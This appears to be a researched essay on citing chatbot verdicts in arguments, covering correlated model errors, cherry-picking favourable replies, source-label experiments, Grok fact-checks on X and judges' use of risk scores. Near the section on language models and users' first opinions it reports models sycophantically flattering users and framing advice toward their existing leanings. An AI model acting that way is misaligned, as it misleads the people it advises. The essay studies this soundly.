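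Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If the models do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. In their tests of 15 models, ρ was about 0.25 for the models' stated answers. Suppose Nadia consults two neutral models, each right 80% of the time. If she is wrong, both will favour her 8% of the time rather than 4%. If the same correlation holds when she is right, both will favour her 68% of the time rather than 64%. Two favourable verdicts then have a ratio of 8.5, compared with 16 for independent ones, and they raise a 50% chance that she is right to 89% rather than 94%. The second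 verdict still adds evidence, but about half as much as an independent one would.

Picking a second model from a different family does not help much more. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. On one version of this measure, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another version, the share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and much of that variation depends on how accurate each model is. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

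Larger panels soon stop adding information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

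where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and for independent judges of the same accuracy the figure would have been 99.99%. These were hard cases, since two-thirds of the questions came from those on which the annotators disagreed most or moderately, and some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But people in a dispute are also likely to be asking about something on which reasonable readers differ.

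Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is to ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For Nadia and Omar, that would mean asking whether Omar agreed to pay and then, in a new conversation, whether he did not. If a model answers yes to both, one of the answers must be wrong. Applied to models' stated answers and corrected for a general tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It cannot expose the rest, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent.

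### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

The best evidence suggests that shared mistakes only slightly limit how far a citing party can shop around for a verdict. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied researchers who use language models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. A typical question was whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The team took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. They then compared each conclusion with the one human labels supported.

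A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where the labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. A researcher who used only the seven best models, since reviewers might object to a weak one, could still produce a false difference in about 70% of cases and a false null result in 68%. The correct conclusion was nearly always available too, so readers could tell little from the published result about whether its author had been honest.

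Honest researchers can also go wrong, since picking a combination at random gave an incorrect conclusion about 31% of the time for the best models, which dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better. A statistical test also differs from a verdict on a quarrel, because a slight shift across thousands of labels can push a result over the conventional threshold for significance. Baumann and colleagues found the most errors close to that threshold, and a verdict on a finely balanced dispute is probably just as easy to tip. They advise researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination they tried.

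### What silence about other answers means

If someone cites one favourable reply and mentions no others, the audience has to decide what to infer from the silence. *Good News and Bad News*, by the economist Paul Milgrom (1981), analyses a similar problem, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold some but cannot misreport any. The paper shows that a sceptical buyer can make him reveal everything that matters.

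Suppose Nadia's friend knows that she asked exactly five times and can recognise a genuine reply. If all five replies favour her, she will show all five. If only four do, she gains nothing by hiding the fifth, because her friend will assume that it went against her. The same reasoning applies to three, two or one. If she shows none, he should conclude that none favoured her, since she would have shown any that did, and that result has a likelihood ratio of 1/1,024. Milgrom found that when a buyer has time for only a few pieces of evidence, the seller shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those.

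All of this depends on the friend knowing that there were five replies. Milgrom pointed out that he was assuming a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left aside the case in which nobody can check how much data there is. That is usually the case with a chatbot, because a friend who sees one screenshot cannot tell whether it is Nadia's only reply or her best of twenty. If he thinks it equally likely that she asked once or five times, the ratio is about 2.06 and even odds become 67%. That figure is too high if she asked five times and too low if she asked once.

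If Nadia cites no answer at all, her silence is ambiguous too, because she may have received an unfavorable answer, received an inconclusive one or never asked. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. He can therefore stay quiet about a poor product and let buyers suppose that he has nothing to report.

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models persuasion by someone who can keep trying in private and hide the failures. Persuasion is still possible if each attempt takes some effort and the audience insists on enough favourable results, because a person who is wrong will fail more often and tend to give up before reaching the required number. But if the audience can take in only a limited number of results, and either attempts take little effort or the stakes are high, a rational audience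 cannot be persuaded. Cited verdicts come close to this case, since asking a chatbot takes almost no effort and a screenshot usually shows one reply. The model also implies that the same evidence deserves less weight from someone with more to gain, who would have tried harder to find it, so a screenshot from Nadia should count for less than one from a bystander.

In theory, the remedy is to make the number of attempts known. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) found in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that being able to run extra tests in secret hurts a sender's credibility only when the audience is unsure how many the sender could run. If everyone knows the limit is three, the sender can run and disclose all three, which proves there are no others. Chatbot users have no such limit, since anyone can open another conversation or account. Nadia could promise to ask only once, in front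 of her friend, but she might already have tried that wording at home. If Omar words the question and chooses the model, her earlier attempts help her much less, though he may have rehearsed too.

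## How opponents and onlookers respond to a chatbot's verdict

When someone cites a chatbot's verdict in a dispute, both the argument in the reply and the label identifying it as an AI's can influence the audience. The argument would be just as good if a person had written it. In the exchange between Musk and Altman, Grok's reply depended mostly on its argument, while Musk's two-word screenshot depended entirely on the label.

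Researchers separate the effect of an argument from the effect of attributing it to an AI by keeping the message the same and changing only what they tell people about its source. In most of these experiments, the argument itself persuaded people, and saying that an AI wrote it added little. In several, the AI label made the message less persuasive.

### The same chatbot under different labels

*Artificial Influence?* is a study of 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Participants in the treatment groups had up to five rounds of conversation with ChatGPT-4o. The researchers told some that they were talking to ChatGPT, others that they were talking to an expert on the topic, and the rest that they were talking to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their beliefs under all three labels, and 29% switched to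 the accurate alternative. The expert label was significantly more persuasive than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label was not.

People who paste a chatbot's reply into an argument usually hope it will count for more than their own word, but this result gives them little reason to expect that. Goel (2025), one of the study's researchers, suggests in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article about the study, that the strength of the content may matter more than who people think is delivering it. If so, a model can persuade people of false claims in the same way.

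Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference in how much GPT-4o persuaded people who thought they were talking to an AI and people who thought they were talking to an expert. The 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Whether the model wrote in a human-like tone also made no significant difference.

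Some people in the expert-label group doubted the label. In comments at the end, 21% of the group suspected an AI, 45% clearly wrote as if their partner had been human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A later experiment did find that a chatbot was more persuasive when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American participants with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. A chatbot argued with them for three rounds about a conspiracy theory they had described. One group knew it was an AI. The other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the conspiracy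 theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 in the first group and 13 in the second. More believers also became sceptics in the second group, 18% compared with 12%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that attitudes to chatbots in general have soured since the earlier experiments. The study's design may also have widened the gap. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group. They also had the model rewrite its replies in a human-like style that was blunter than usual, which may have jarred people who knew they were talking to an AI. Ballot and colleagues think the style is an unlikely explanation, because Boissin and colleagues had varied it without changing the effect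 of the label.

In all three experiments, participants argued with the model themselves and could get answers to their own objections. Someone reading a chatbot's reply to another person's question cannot do that without starting their own conversation, so a pasted reply will probably persuade an opponent less than these results suggest.

### The machine heuristic

Ballot and colleagues based their prediction on the idea of a machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine's output has the qualities they associate with machines, such as objectivity and having no stake in the outcome. If most people reason this way, "ChatGPT says so" should be more convincing than "I say so", especially in a dispute where everyone suspects everyone else of taking sides.

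In earlier research that Ballot and colleagues review, Republicans in the United States rated news and fact-checks credited to an AI as less biased than those credited to people. One study they cite, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024), found in three experiments with 3,978 participants that fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones when they knew that AI had been involved. This shows only that the AI label did not undermine the fact-checks, which is a weaker finding than an advantage for AI.

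Ballot and colleagues found the heuristic only among some participants. Of those who knew they were talking to an AI, the people who said they trusted AI more than humans to discuss their beliefs rated the chatbot as more neutral and changed their minds more. On average, though, participants rated the chatbot as less neutral when it was labeled as an AI than when it was labeled as a human, and felt more strongly that it was pushing its opinion on them. The questions about trust came after the conversation, so some people may have trusted AI more because it had persuaded them. *Artificial Influence?* found no sign that seeing AI as objective or knowledgeable made the ChatGPT label more effective.

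Labeling a judgment as an AI's may therefore help with people who already think highly of AI, but with everyone else it may have no effect or do some harm. The person citing the chatbot can easily misjudge this. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people who had received a flattering reply described it as objective or fair. They had asked the question and liked the answer, and an opponent doesn't have those reasons to think the chatbot neutral.

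### Showing someone else an AI-generated argument

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, came closer to a real dispute, where one person shows another what an AI wrote. Their 199 British participants read dialogues between fictional people about medicine, finance and politics. In one, Robert is unsure whether to take Celunova, an invented stomach medicine. Diane advises him to take it and shows him a supporting post. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, but the researchers described the source in four different ways. Participants then estimated how likely Robert was to take the medicine, from 0 to 100.

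| Stated source of the post | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The average citizen scored significantly higher than the plain AI in health and finance, but the difference in politics fell just short of significance. Describing the AI as trained on medical, financial or political data made no significant difference. Someone who cites an AI may therefore gain less than they expect by stressing that it is specialised.

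The content of the post mattered too. Under the plain AI label, a health post with statistics scored 73.7 and one with a patient's story scored 47.9. That difference of about 26 points is larger than the 21-point gap between the AI and the doctor. The difference between statistics and stories was smaller in finance, and in politics it was not significant under the plain AI label.

These ratings are predictions about Robert, not reports of what participants would do themselves, and people may overestimate how much others distrust AI. Diane had also come across the post online rather than asking a chatbot, and an answer about Robert's own symptoms might have impressed him more.

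Other findings on labels are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use or share the advice. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source of either. In a third, labeling a message as AI-written did little to weaken it if it suited the reader's personality. Someone who scoffs at a chatbot's verdict may still act on it. A model's advantage from writing well can also shrink when readers learn that an AI wrote the text.

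### When an opponent says the chatbot is biased

An opponent who cannot rebut the argument behind a chatbot's verdict can still attack the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, measured how well this works. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters say. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation.

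Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models can have biases, which their developers try to correct. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these two groups got a stronger warning, which also described Sam Altman's possible political ties and included a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

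Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. The difference was clearer among people who started out strongly convinced, of whom 34.4% reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% after the stronger one. Both Democrats and Republicans responded to the warnings, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

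The conversation transcripts show that participants wrote and argued more after the stronger warning. Calling a bot biased may therefore prolong a dispute without removing the bot's influence on it.

In Walton's terms, the charge of bias undercuts the verdict without showing that it is false. Most of the persuasive effect remained after the warning, which is reasonable if the participants were responding to arguments they could judge for themselves. The same charge would probably weaken a bare verdict such as "Elon Musk" more, because they could judge only its source. In a real dispute, however, the warning usually comes from an opponent who wants to discredit the verdict, and onlookers may discount the warning for that reason.

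A visible political leaning does not stop people from following a chatbot. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one and then rated their trust again. The bots leaned left or right, and participants could see which news outlets they relied on. Correct fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the bot leaned the opposite way from the participant. A politically distant bot was less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were also distant from the participant. It reduced trust in false headlines as well as a politically closer bot did.

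### Calling a chatbot into a public thread

On X, people can bring a chatbot into an ongoing argument by replying to a post, tagging Grok and asking a question. Grok's answer appears in the same thread. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the bot in the six months after its integration into X.

A public request avoids some of the problems with screenshots. Everyone in the thread can read the question, and the asker cannot simply hide an unfavourable answer. Users who call on Grok to discredit a post risk having it call the post true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied verification requests from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4% to be true. An asker can lower the risk by trying the question in a private chat first, so onlookers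 cannot be sure they are seeing a first attempt.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined what people use the bot for, based on a random sample of 169,137 prompts and replies. The sample ran from 7 March to 28 May 2025, the first months in which Grok was available on X in this way. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. Requests for information were the largest group, at 36.6%. Verification requests such as "Is this true?" made up 17.8%, and debate requests such as "Who is right?" made up 12.5%.

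The figure for debate is only a rough guide to how often people use Grok to settle disputes. The category also includes "What do you think about this?" and a question about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. But a verification request can also be part of an argument, particularly when the asker already believes the post is false. In addition, the language model's classifications matched those of two research assistants only moderately well.

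Some requests to Grok are not sincere questions. Wack and Warren used another language model to assess each request's sincerity, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. In their own spot-checks, they found users tagging Grok to mock whoever had written the post. Such users may not care what Grok answers, because by tagging it they have already cast doubt on the post in public.

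Most of these exchanges reach only the asker, perhaps the opponent and a few others. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had been displayed 44 times on X and had no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80% of the prompts were replies within existing threads, where few casual readers see them. The few replies that reach far more people are the ones that news reports describe.

Most users, 76.8%, called on Grok only once during the period. Debate requests made up 18.6% of repeat users' prompts, compared with 10.3% for people who asked once. This may be because argumentative people find the bot useful, or because they simply post more. Bobek and colleagues suggest that some people avoid asking again because relying on AI in public may harm their reputation.

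Grok's answers have few readers but arrive quickly. In early 2026, the median answer came 59 seconds after the question. The main alternative on X is Community Notes, in which users write corrections and X displays a note once people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, only 3.3% had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. X's rules also prevent it from displaying a note that says a post is accurate, so if someone doubts a true post, Grok may be the only source in the thread that publicly confirms it.

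Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project what participation would have been without Grok. Requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes on X in the same months could have contributed, but if Grok was the cause, onlookers now have fewer human corrections to compare with its verdicts.

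### Personal attacks on people who correct others

Citing Grok may protect people from personal attacks as well as help them persuade the audience. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compares 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. The corrections addressed five kinds of false claim, including election denial, vaccine myths and stories that mass shootings were staged. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, such as an insult to the writer's intelligence, while none of the Grok corrections had.

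A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. With none in 50, the true rate is probably below about 6%, compared with 72% for the human corrections. Caramancion suggests that people see a correction through Grok as the judgment of an outside system, which gives them less reason to turn on the user. The verdict would then protect the user from hostility, much as a score can protect an official from blame.

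But 100 observed cases cannot show that Grok caused the difference, because the users chose how to correct people. Those who ask a bot may be more polite, pick calmer threads or have fewer hostile followers. The Grok group also included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, without contradicting anyone. To isolate Grok's effect, a researcher would have to randomly assign the same correction, under similar posts, to come from either a person or the bot.

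The sampling may also have widened the gap, because it included only corrections that had at least one reply. A human correction qualified only if somebody had responded to it, possibly with an insult. A request to Grok may have qualified through Grok's own answer, even if no person had replied. The reply requirement would also mean that 72% overstates the risk for human corrections in general, since the figure leaves out those that people ignored.

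This could explain the whole difference only if people had responded to almost none of the Grok corrections. Suppose that corrections with a human response draw an attack 72% of the time, whoever made them. If two of the 50 Grok corrections had a human response, the chance that neither drew an attack would be 0.28², or about 8%. With three, it would be about 2%. This remains possible, because Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually get no response. Angry users may also have replied to Grok's answer instead of to the person who asked for it, and the study counted only replies directed at the correction.

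Judging what counts as a personal attack also takes some interpretation. Caramancion reports no second coder, and anyone reading the threads could see which corrections involved Grok. The result is a good reason to run an experiment, but it isn't strong evidence that tagging Grok will help someone avoid insults.

### Different bots for different sides

Opponents can accept different chatbots. Altman's side and Musk each cited the other's chatbot, which made the verdicts more striking. Ordinary users seem to choose chatbots along party lines.

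Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service with its own X account, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which fits earlier results from professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people.

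When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so each side could cite a bot that supported it. In the remaining cases, about a third, they disagreed less sharply.

Wack and Warren found higher agreement when they put a sample of posts to one of Perplexity's models, which matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These percentages exclude claims that Perplexity could not resolve and posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer, so they measure agreement only when both bots gave a clear verdict. Even then, a user who dislikes Grok's verdict has roughly a one-in-five chance of getting the opposite one from Perplexity.

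Renault and colleagues also tested how people respond to the bots' fact-checks, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading them made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. When the researchers revealed which bot had written a fact-check, responses split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

The name of the bot can matter more than the fact that it is an AI, because some onlookers take "Grok says this is false" as a sign of whose side the speaker is on before they have read any of the reasons. A person who wants to convince the other party would do better to quote the evidence in Grok's answer than to lead with Grok's name. But hiding where they found the evidence gives an opponent who later discovers the source a new reason to distrust them.

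### How accurate Grok's fact-checks are

Onlookers who follow Grok's verdicts will often get good advice, but the risk of error is large. Renault and colleagues compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so even an excellent bot could not have come close to 100%, but both bots still scored significantly below the human figure.

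Wack and Warren cite a revised version of the paper, which uses 188 posts and narrows the gap. In it, the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The earlier version found that Grok did better through developer access than as a bot on X, where its agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from their agreement with each other. As with Klem and Peters's tests of sycophancy, results from developer access may not reflect what the public sees.

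A chatbot's average accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on breaking news, when people most want a quick verdict. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) thinks that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but advises against trusting it on breaking news. He gives examples of false claims it made about American strikes on Iran, the attack at Bondi Beach and Alex Pretti's death, and notes that X's head of product has publicly corrected it. Grok's record on the 2026 war in Iran was mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) looked at Grok's replies mentioning Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, and found that some were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers.

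When the bot is wrong, people may use its verdict against someone who is telling the truth. On 26 July 2025, Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana took a picture of a girl seeking food at a community kitchen in Gaza. The picture spread widely on X, where Grok wrongly identified the girl as a Yazidi fleeing ISIS in Syria in 2014. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that people repeated this claim and called for the picture to be flagged as misinformation.

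Asking another bot does not always expose such a mistake. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that users cited both Grok and ChatGPT to claim that photographs California governor Gavin Newsom had posted were fake. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found both bots were wrong. To an onlooker, the two verdicts would have looked like independent confirmation.

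People do not reliably notice these errors. In the experiments by He and colleagues, incorrect and inconclusive fact-checks also changed how much participants trusted a headline, even though the bots cited sources and participants could ask as many questions as they liked. An earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at judging headlines. Models have improved much since then, so errors are rarer, but people may also be less inclined to look for them.

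The best protection is a source that readers can check, but Grok often doesn't give one. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. So it is fair for an opponent to ask "Which report?", and the person who called on Grok should be able to answer without asking Grok again.

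## When decision-makers follow algorithmic advice and when they ignore it

Judges, benefits officials and managers often receive a score or recommendation from decision-support software before they decide a case, and most are allowed to reject it. An official usually has to record a reason for her decision and can cite the score as that reason, whereas someone reading a chatbot's reply on X can ignore it without explaining why. How much weight the official's reason deserves depends on what she does when she disagrees with a score.

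### Telling automation bias, aversion and selective adherence apart

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because an algorithm produced it, even if it is at least as accurate as a person's. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches what one already believed. A single decision rarely shows which of these explains it. An official who refuses a claim that the system scored as doubtful may have trusted the score too much or may have wanted to refuse it anyway.

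Experimenters can learn more about how advice affects decisions by asking people for a judgment before and after they see it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues compare both judgments with the right answer. A switch is harmful if someone drops a correct judgment for wrong advice, and helpful if they drop a wrong judgment for correct advice. If they agreed with the advice from the start, it did not change their decision.

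Frequent harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, suggest automation bias, particularly if participants also had evidence against the advice. Labeling the same advice as human or algorithmic, as in the chatbot experiments, shows whether people follow it because it comes from a machine. If they follow it equally often under either label, they may simply trust advice too much. If they follow it less when it is labeled algorithmic, that suggests aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues published the original demonstration of this aversion in 2015, in which people bet on human and algorithmic predictions, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026). People also tend to lose trust faster in an algorithm than in a human adviser who makes the same mistakes, as Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch note in *Managerial advice-taking*.

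Researchers test for selective adherence by varying whether the advice fits what participants already believe. They also need a comparison group that gets no advice, because someone prejudiced against a group will make harsh decisions about its members anyway, and those decisions will match harsh advice. The comparison group shows how much of that agreement prejudice alone would produce.

Discounting unwelcome advice can also be reasonable. An official who has seen a claimant's payslips might put the odds that the claim is honest at 4 to 1. If an algorithm then gives the claim a score that is three times as likely for a dishonest claim as for an honest one, Bayes' rule still leaves the odds at 4 to 3 in favour of honesty. An official who reasons correctly will therefore reject some scores that contradict her first opinion. Rejecting them is a mistake when that opinion rests on a stereotype,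 or when she counts evidence twice because the score already includes it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) concludes from an experiment that people who get qualitative advice from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as evidence with a known likelihood ratio. A small exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people who are more confident in their first answer are less likely to switch when an AI disagrees. The analysis covered 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI, and the pattern held after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right.

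### Experiments with citizens, civil servants and police

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc introduced the idea of selective adherence to research on public administration. Their *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2022) describes three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias. They could still have relied too much on both sources.

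The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. These results suggest that people can use an algorithm's advice to support a prejudice, but not that they do so more readily than with a human expert's advice.

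In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants again showed no automation bias, but they showed no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants may also differ from other citizens, or the effect in the second experiment may be less robust than it looked. Aschauer and colleagues cite the work only as showing that people use advice more when it confirms their prejudices. They omit the result for civil servants, the group most relevant to disputes with public bodies.

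*‘Just like I thought’* provides better evidence about officials. In this experiment, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. The study concerned professional intuition rather than ethnic stereotypes, so it supports only the broader version of selective adherence. The researchers see both an advantage and a drawback in the result, because officers who don't trust the system blindly can correct its mistakes but can also reject a fair recommendation that would have corrected their own.

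### Language models and the user's first opinion

Unlike a risk score, which is the same whatever the official hopes to see, a chatbot may be sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants worked through decision problems of kinds economists often study. They said which way they were leaning, consulted a language model and then made a final choice. In all 30 problems, the standard model was significantly more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than unflattering, and it framed its advice in a way that favoured the participant's first inclination.

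When a chatbot tends to agree with its user, the usual patterns are harder to tell apart. An official who follows a chatbot every time looks like a case of automation bias, but if it mostly returns her own opinion, she is in effect following herself and rarely gets contrary advice to ignore. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points out that a model can flatter someone and still mention a fact or counterargument that improves her choice, so a friendly tone alone does not prove that the advice was bad.

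*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI advice increased people's certainty more when it matched their first judgment than when it did not. An official could therefore become more certain of a decision that the AI had hardly tested.

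It is less clear whether people act on a chatbot's advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic. Donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. This looks like algorithm appreciation in people's opinions but not in their behaviour. However, the effects could cancel out in the average if a chatbot encourages generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less.

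These studies do not directly test whether officials follow a language model selectively. A direct test would need to give officials model-written advice randomly assigned to agree or disagree with their first judgment. Older research on automation bias gives some reason for concern. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises reviews of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice when they are mentally overloaded. It adds that a language model's fluent explanations can make its advice seem more credible.

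### Judges who overrule risk scores

In many American courts, a program calculates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends that the bail judge release or detain them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

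Defendants whom judges treated more harshly than the program recommended were more likely to be non-white, homeless or without a listed telephone than those whom judges released as recommended. They also had more previous arrests and convictions, so the comparison does not show that race caused the harsher treatment.

A 2011 Kentucky policy recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The median judge overruled this recommendation about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). A 2019 study cited by The Intercept (2020) found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set cash bail for those who were Black. The researcher Megan Stevenson said that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

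Much of the gap may come from differences between judges rather than from individual judges reading the same label in two ways. Albright (2024) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that Black defendants in Kentucky benefited less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores did. This was mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations.

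Judges who ignore race can still produce a racial disparity if they follow algorithmic advice at different rates. In a hypothetical example, a program recommends leniency in 100 of Judge A's cases and 100 of Judge B's. Judge A follows half of these recommendations and Judge B follows all of them, both without regard to race. If 80 of A's defendants and 20 of B's are Black, and the rest are white, then 60% of Black defendants and 90% of white defendants get leniency. A Black defendant denied leniency by Judge A could not prove discrimination from that judge's record alone, because the disparity appears only when someone compares the two courts.

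### Advice as cover for mistakes

A recommendation can change a decision even when it gives the decision-maker no new information. Kentucky judges already had access to the risk levels before June 2011, when the state added recommendations. If judges cared only about predicting risk, the recommendations should have made no difference, but lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50%.

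Part of the rise occurred because the same policy required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Albright (2025) estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright thinks they made mistakes less harmful to the judge, because if a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant is arrested again, some of the blame goes to the legislature that set the policy. The data fit that theory but do not rule out others, such as judges treating the recommendation as a sign of what their colleagues considered normal.

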